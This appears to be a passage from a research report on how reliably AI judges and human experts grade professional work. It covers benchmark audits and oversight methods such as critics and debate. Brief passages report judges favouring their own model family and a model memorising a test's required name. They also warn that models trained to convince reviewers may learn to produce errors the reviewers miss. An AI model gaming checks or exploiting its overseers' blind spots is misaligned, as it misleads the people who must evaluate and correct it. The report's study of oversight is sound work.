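Longer legal writing is harder to grade, even for lawyers. When three legal experts scored the same law exam answers for *LEXam* (2025), the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and an AI grader's marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee. An AI judge that does well on PRBench's separate yes-or-no criteria may therefore not do as well when grading a whole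 legal essay.

### With neither

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. The researchers wrote 25 questions a client might ask about dietetics and 25 about mental health, and produced two answers to each. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their own fields, and an AI judge did the same in both fields.

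The experts agreed with the judge 68 percent of the time in dietetics and 64 percent in mental health. Random guessing would have matched their choices half the time, so agreement corrected for chance is only about 0.36 and 0.28. But people also disagree about which of two answers is better. InstructGPT's labelers, who compared ordinary chatbot answers, agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. The judge's agreement with the dietitians may therefore be closer to that of a second dietitian than 68 percent suggests.

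The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it has only 50 questions and a judge from 2024. But its low figures fit the pattern in later studies, in which judges do better when someone gives them a standard. One would expect this pattern if experts contribute mainly by supplying tasks and rubrics.

### Long work products

Lawyers, engineers and accountants mostly produce documents, drawings and spreadsheets, which are harder to grade than chatbot answers. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of such work. It collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and released 220 of them. Experts in each occupation receive the request, the source files and two or more finished pieces of work, and rank the pieces without knowing which a person made.

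OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Each comparison scores 1 if the model's work wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's work wins. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. If an expert prefers the model's spreadsheet and the grader calls it a tie, their agreement is 0.5.

The automated grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7 percent, compared with 70.8 percent between experts. Chance agreement on this scale is 50 percent, so the grader's margin over chance (15.7 points) was about three-quarters of the experts' margin (20.8 points).

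The 5-point gap probably understates the grader's weakness, for two reasons. First, it excludes 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't handle them reliably. The grader had no internet access, could run only Python, sometimes displayed fonts incorrectly and processed sounds other than speech poorly. Second, the grader was less reliable on work by strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that models often favor their own answers. A developer that trains a model with a judge from the same family would face this problem throughout the training run.

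Experts also agreed with each other less as the models' work improved. They can easily tell a bad report from a professional's, but they can disagree about which of two good reports is better, depending on how much they care about layout, tone or detail. If models keep improving, experts' verdicts on such comparisons may become a less reliable standard.

Human grading at this scale is expensive. OpenAI sampled each model three times per task and had three experts grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour, so grading one model took about 2,000 hours of expert time, which would cost about $220,000 at Mercor's average rate.

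Developers could save money by having experts grade a few cases and using their verdicts to correct the AI grader's errors on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half. If the result carries over to comparisons like GDPval's, OpenAI would still need about 1,000 hours of expert time to test a new frontier model with the same precision. This is a good reason for developers to keep paying experts for evaluation even after AI judges have taken over most grading in training.

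*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) relied on human graders to test how much remote work AI could automate. Akyürek and colleagues count the expense of expert judges among the test's drawbacks. GDPval's exclusions suggest why the expense may be justified, since an AI grader that has trouble with fonts and music would be a poor judge of a freelance designer's brochure or a composer's soundtrack.

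Mercor's APEX-Agents relies on rubrics. Vidgen and colleagues published the prompts, rubrics, model solutions and files for all 480 tasks, so outside researchers could hire lawyers and bankers to regrade the answers and measure the judge's errors. These errors can matter more on long tasks. Suppose a judge marks each criterion correctly 95 percent of the time, with independent errors. On a rubric of 17 criteria, roughly PRBench's average, it would grade the whole rubric correctly only 42 percent of the time (0.95¹⁷). A test that requires a model to meet every criterion is therefore much more sensitive to a judge's errors than one that gives partial credit.

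Kirgis and colleagues used graders who knew the task even better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), they gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents completed all of the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the results, found no substantial progress on the research questions and rejected both.

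This study tested AI agents as researchers, and Kirgis and colleagues didn't measure whether an AI judge would have reached the same verdict. But it does show a difficulty with judging by rubric. PaperBench's rubrics could list the results to reproduce because those results were already published. If a rubric were based on an unpublished paper's findings, a judge using it might reject an agent's different but equally good answer to the same question.

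### Whether newer judges do better

Most of these studies used judges from 2024 and 2025, and the leading models are now far more capable. That should help most where the judge has to decide for itself what counts as a good answer. A model that can answer more finance questions correctly can also judge more of them well. But developers replace tasks that their models have mastered with harder ones, so a model that grades its own work will keep getting questions it can't answer.

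On ProfBench, better general reasoning alone did little to close the gap between AI judges and experts in 2025. GPT-4.1 mini reached a macro-F1 of 0.764, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting reached 0.783, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.792. The experts' kappa corresponds to a macro-F1 of about 0.96.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) uses a current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to judge financial spreadsheets built by AI agents. The judge opens each workbook and marks it against a rubric. Experts checked 1,152 of its verdicts, but these came from only 12 attempts. The researchers also regraded 303 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1, a stronger and more expensive judge, and found it stricter. While helping to choose the judge, the experts had also noticed that stronger models flagged more violations. If those violations were real, weaker judges had been missing errors and scoring the spreadsheets too high.

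Researchers sometimes check AI judges only against other AI judges, which is cheaper than paying experts but measures only whether the judges agree with each other. In *FinProBench* (2026), models by four developers judged work on 20 finance tasks and gave the same verdict 89.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. That is higher than the agreement between PRBench's experts. It suggests that the criteria are clear, but four models that learned from much of the same text could also misunderstand an accounting rule in the same way, and only an accountant's verdict would reveal the error.

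### Where judges have reached the experts' level

| Field and type of work | What the judge receives | Evidence | Has the judge reached the experts' level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and finance, questions and advice | Expert rubric | Akyürek and colleagues | Yes, though the experts often disagreed |
| Finance and consulting, reports | Expert rubric | Wang and colleagues | No |
| Physics and chemistry, reports | Expert rubric | Wang and colleagues | No, though it comes closer in physics |
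| Medicine, conversations | Expert rubric | HealthBench | Less certain, as physicians also agree less |
| Machine learning, reproducing papers | Expert rubric | Starace and colleagues | No, according to the researchers |
| Statute law, questions | Official answer | *Beyond Case Law* | No, it falls short even of non-lawyers with the same answers |
| Dietetics and mental health, advice | Nothing | Szymanski and colleagues | Doubtful for 2024 judges |
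| 44 occupations, finished work | Source files and competing work | Patwardhan and colleagues | Not quite, with 12 tasks left out |

The two finance results are opposite, so the field alone doesn't determine whether an AI judge is good enough. The length of the work, the precision of the rubric and the consistency of the experts also affect the result. A developer that wants to replace its accountants with an AI judge would have to compare the two on its own tasks.

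### Applying a standard, writing it and noticing what it leaves out

An expert who grades a report without a rubric decides what a good report should contain, checks whether this one contains it, and may notice a problem that nobody had anticipated. The studies with rubrics measure only the checking. GPT-4.1 matches the experts on PRBench when it grades with their rubric, which already lists what a good answer to a tax question must include. If it had written the rubric itself, it might have left out half the points.

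Krumdick and colleagues come closest to measuring how well a judge can write its own standard. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote the reference answer and then graded with it. On questions it had answered wrongly, its agreement with the analysts was 0.24 with its own reference and 0.67 with one written by a person, so it could apply a standard that it couldn't have written. Writing standards is hard for people too, as reviewers said that 41.4 percent of the criteria written by ProfBench's experts needed improvement.

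GDPval and the study of dietitians and psychologists don't separate whether an AI judge has the right criteria from whether it applies them correctly. A judge may prefer the wrong meal plan because it lacks the criteria for a diabetic client's diet, or because it has them but misreads the plan. Both errors lower the agreement rate equally, but a rubric would fix only the first.

Agreement on a rubric's criteria can't measure whether a judge notices what the rubric leaves out. In the bakery example, the email that promised every customer a free croissant met all three original criteria, so an expert and an AI judge marking it against them would both give it full marks. To find out whether the AI judge would have noticed the problem with the croissant promise, researchers would have to let both graders object to things the rubric doesn't mention and then compare their objections.

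## Audits of expert work: where human supervision also fails

Agreement studies use experts' verdicts as the answer key, so any disagreement between an AI judge and an expert counts as the judge's error, even if the expert is wrong. Developers rarely let outsiders inspect the expert work they train on, but auditors have rechecked several well-known tests that experts wrote or approved. The auditors, usually with help from AI models, found faults in a large share of the problems.

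### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits a short program that computes its answer and gets one point if the answer is correct, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains. The score therefore depends on whether the mathematician stated the problem properly and found the right answer.

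Early human reviews suggested that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After a thorough human review, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June, a total of 42 percent of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical".

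The final error rate was about eight times the early estimate. A stricter definition of an error may explain some of the difference, but a model that can solve the problems is also well placed to expose bad answer keys, because its answer will differ from the key. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports earlier cases of this. While testing GPT-5.2, Epoch found two faulty problems on which it had wrongly denied credit to some versions of the model.

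Models scored higher on the corrected set, though their ranking hardly changed. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35 to 72.5 percent on the hardest tier and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. That is 17 of 48 problems before the corrections and about 30 of 41 after, excluding the tier's two public problems. Epoch corrected only 12 problems in this tier, so the corrections could explain nearly all of the 13 extra solutions only if the model solved every corrected problem. Some of the rise probably came from differences between the two runs.

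### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Its agent Crow compared the official answers with published research, and independent experts also took part. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. The other 20 percent depended on how one read the question.

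FutureHouse's figure was 29 percent, give or take 3.7 points, as quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. An answer that conflicts with published papers isn't necessarily wrong, because papers can be wrong too. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later did its own check and found 18 percent. A different reviewing method raised that figure to 25 percent for the same health-focused questions. Scale counted expert disagreement, so its figures also include some answers that are merely debatable.

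FutureHouse blamed the way the exam was built. The exam accepted only questions that leading models failed, and reviewers spent just a few minutes on each question without having to check its accuracy fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Such a filter can raise the share of wrong answers. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers. Models correctly answer 80 percent of the sound questions, but are marked wrong on all 50 flawed ones because the official answer is wrong. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and 50 flawed ones, which raises the error rate from 5 percent to about 21 percent.

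| Official answer | Questions submitted | Questions that models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 950 | 190 |
| Wrong | 50 | 50 |
| Share wrong | 5% | 21% |

The experts were right 95 percent of the time, yet a fifth of the finished exam is wrong. The same problem affects training tasks, because developers want tasks that their models often fail. Zhipu's filter for GLM-5 kept only problems that stronger models could solve. This offers some protection, because a strong model will seldom give the same wrong answer as the answer key, but the developer of the strongest model can't use such a filter.

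### Faulty software tests

SWE-bench turns real bug fixes in open-source Python programs into problems. A model reads a description of the bug and edits the code, and it succeeds if the edited code passes tests from the original fix. In 2024 OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check of 138 of those 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent). At least 16 percent of the full set was therefore faulty, even though three experts had already reviewed each problem.

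One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another problem, the original programmers had fixed three faults together. The description included only one of these faults, but the tests checked all three.

The programmers wrote these tests to check their own repair, and someone later used them to grade other solutions. The programmers may have done nothing wrong, but even good professional work can produce bad training material when it is reused.

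OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how it used both AI and people:

1. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 suspicious tasks.
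2. AI agents investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, which left 200 tasks marked as broken.
3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion first and only then looked at the AI analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. This range is lower partly because it leaves out overly lenient tests, which make a task easier. In OpenAI's audit, the engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1 percent.

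Leading models had passed 80.3 percent of these tasks. If 30 percent were broken, then at least 10 percent of the set must have been broken tasks that the models passed. Two likely reasons are lenient tests and memorization. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them showed that it had memorized the required parameter name from the program's release notes.

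### Mistakes and legitimate disagreements

Some of these faults are plain mistakes. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a public FrontierMath example with a formula that made no sense. A reader reported it, and the problem's author agreed.

Two experts can also disagree without either making a mistake. When mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI-written proofs, they counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were borderline, which left their scores slightly uncertain, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Harvard FAS reports that some answers needed minor revisions because of mathematical errors, and others because they didn't cite earlier work adequately. Two mathematicians can understand a proof equally well and still differ on how much a missing citation matters.

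A useful way to tell the two apart is to ask whether more evidence would settle the matter. For example, evidence can settle the argument that readers of the post about Humanity's Last Exam had over a question on what snakeflies eat. One reader pointed out that nobody has ever found a snakefly in New Zealand, so there could be no record of one feeding on species there. According to an insect encyclopedia, people introduced snakeflies to the country, but they never became established.

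Mistakes and disagreements also affect training differently. Suppose a model writes 64 answers to a problem whose answer key is wrong. Forty answers are correct and score 0, four match the key and score 1, and reinforcement learning makes the wrong answer more likely. If no answer matches the key, the model learns nothing from that problem. Software tests that are too strict train a model to guess the names the tests require, and tests that are too lenient reward incomplete fixes.

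When experts legitimately disagree, the effect on training depends on how many of them the developer asks. If 60 percent of doctors prefer a brief answer and 40 percent a detailed one, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the brief answer a reward only about 0.4 higher. A 90 to 10 split would make the difference 2.2. The reward model can therefore reflect how divided opinion is, though reinforcement learning may still push the trained model toward the more popular style. If the developer asks only one doctor, or has her write the rubric, the training data doesn't separate her taste from medical fact.

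A developer should correct mistakes, but deleting every disputed example would be unwise because it would leave mostly easy cases. Having several experts work independently helps to find both mistakes and disputed examples, but it multiplies the cost, which may be why relying on a single reviewer is tempting.

### Labelers who use AI for their paid work

Experts may also submit answers they did not write. In an early study of this problem, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent used a language model. They checked whether workers had pasted in text rather than typed it, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries of these abstracts from machine-written ones.

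*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, a follow-up by Veselovsky and other colleagues, tested ways to reduce AI use. About 30 percent of workers used AI when given no instructions about it. Asking them not to and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained less of the essential information. A vendor that enforces a ban may therefore receive worse work, at least on simple tasks.

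These were crowd workers doing a short task, so the percentages are weak evidence about lawyers or doctors today. But the problem continues. Contractors training OpenAI's models have told 404 Media that some of them use AI to grade answers despite a ban, and many Mechanical Turk workers were using AI before Amazon closed the site.

When labelers use AI without declaring it, the developer pays human rates for AI feedback. Undeclared use can also make an AI judge look better than it is. Suppose a judge agrees with independent experts on 70 percent of answers. If a fifth of the "expert" verdicts are copied from that judge, the measured agreement rises to 76 percent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 100). If the labeler used a rival company's model, the developer may also be training on that model's output without knowing it.

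Experts' use of AI is not cheating when the customer knows about it and can decide when the expert sees the model's opinion. Mercor's lawyers write rubrics with the help of an AI assistant, and the engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro read an AI analysis. OpenAI had those engineers reach their own view first, which makes it less likely that they simply agreed with the AI agents.

Vendors can look for the same signs as Veselovsky and colleagues did, such as pasted text, machine-like wording and improbably fast work. These signs are weaker evidence in expert work. A grade from 1 to 7 or a one-line criterion gives a classifier little text to analyze, and a worker can avoid pasting by reading an AI's answer on a phone and typing it in. A reviewer on a video call, like the one Fowler had to wait for, is harder to fool because the reviewer can ask why a criterion carries so much weight. These calls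 take more expert time, and a worker who understands the rubric could pass even if an AI came up with it.

### Experts working with AI critics

OpenAI tested a more open combination of people and AI with CriticGPT, a model trained to find faults in ChatGPT's code (McAleese et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted bugs into code ChatGPT had written and explained each one as if they had just discovered it. The model also learned from comparisons which critiques people found most useful, as in RLHF.

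- **People alone** caught fewer bugs than CriticGPT did, even though they were contractors paid to review code.
- **CriticGPT alone** caught the most bugs, or about as many as the pair, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. On bugs that had occurred naturally, graders preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.
- **People with CriticGPT** caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

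People working with CriticGPT helped mainly by rejecting its false alarms. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless. Most of those tasks did not involve code.

The more recent audit of SWE-bench Pro used much stronger models and had a different result. The five engineers marked 49 more tasks as broken than the agents and their supervising researcher did, so they were doing more than rejecting false alarms. They also had few false alarms to reject, since they confirmed 249 of the filter's 286 flags (87 percent).

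But OpenAI designed this as an audit rather than an experiment, so no group of engineers worked without the AI analysis. Engineers also reviewed only the tasks that the filter had flagged, so faults in the other 445 tasks could have escaped both the filter and the engineers. The same problem arises whenever AI decides what experts review, because they can correct its false alarms but don't see the faults it misses.

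### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

In these audits, experts could decide whether a fault was real once someone pointed it out. For some of the newest AI work, even that decision can take months. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

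Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks that every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. For an earlier release, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model had produced a Lean proof for each of the ten results.

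Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A wrong sign invalidated an argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, as thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

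He also argues that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. This argument is reasonable for the famous results, which attract the most readers, but weaker for the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own specialty and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious.

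Ordinary AI judges offer limited help. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* reports that the mathematician Melissa Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the results, and the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. Unless the model found a specific faulty step, its verdict may reflect only how unlikely the claim sounded.

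A Lean proof removes much of this work but not all of it. The computer checks that the proof establishes the statement it receives, which may not be the statement people care about. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem, but writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The computer will accept a proof of this much easier statement. In Epoch AI's test of 68 problems, AI wrote the formal statements for 18, and Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* acknowledges that some may contain errors.

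OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, shows a similar gap. It came with a Lean proof in September 2026, but a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper, according to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. A reader who trusts the computer's check can therefore believe the theorem but still learn the wrong argument for it.

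### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't readily judge themselves. People may lack the time or the knowledge, or there may be too much work to judge. More expert hours help with the lack of time, but less with the other two problems.

In the mathematics case, finding specialists with time to check the proofs is a bigger obstacle than money. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results lack a Lean proof. If a specialist needs two weeks to check each one, the work would take about 17,000 hours and cost about $1.9 million at Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, which OpenAI could easily afford. But only a few people may understand a given problem well enough, and they have other work. Refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more, while the model needs the equivalent of three hours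 to produce another one. The Harvard graders reviewed their proofs in two intensive days, but they had a much smaller set and had to gather the right specialists in one place.

Extra reviewers help only if they can see the error. If each has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a mistake, at least one of five reviewers will catch it 83 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But no number of reviewers will catch a mistake that depends on a fact none of them knows. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for convincing its reviewers may learn to produce the errors they overlook.

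Researchers therefore look for ways to make each hour of human judgment go further:

- **Critics.** A model such as CriticGPT points to possible faults, and a person decides whether they are real. This works if checking a particular fault is easier than finding it.
- **Decomposition.** Models divide a long task into parts small enough for people to check. Errors can survive in the way the parts fit together.
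- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers, and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. A person who couldn't have found the answer may still be able to tell who won the argument.
- **Formal proof.** A computer checks the steps, so people need to check only the statement and the definitions it uses. Few tasks outside mathematics and software can be written this precisely.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued about a question on it, and a judge who hadn't read the story picked the answer. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, but a debate about whether a contract will hold up in court would have no such text to settle it.

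The experiment used questions with known answers so that researchers could tell whether the judges were right. Researchers throughout the field can test a supervision method only on questions somebody can already answer, by giving them to people who know less, but developers most need the method for questions whose answers nobody knows. Errors in the answer key also make a test less reliable, and those in FrontierMath remained for more than a year despite review by mathematicians.
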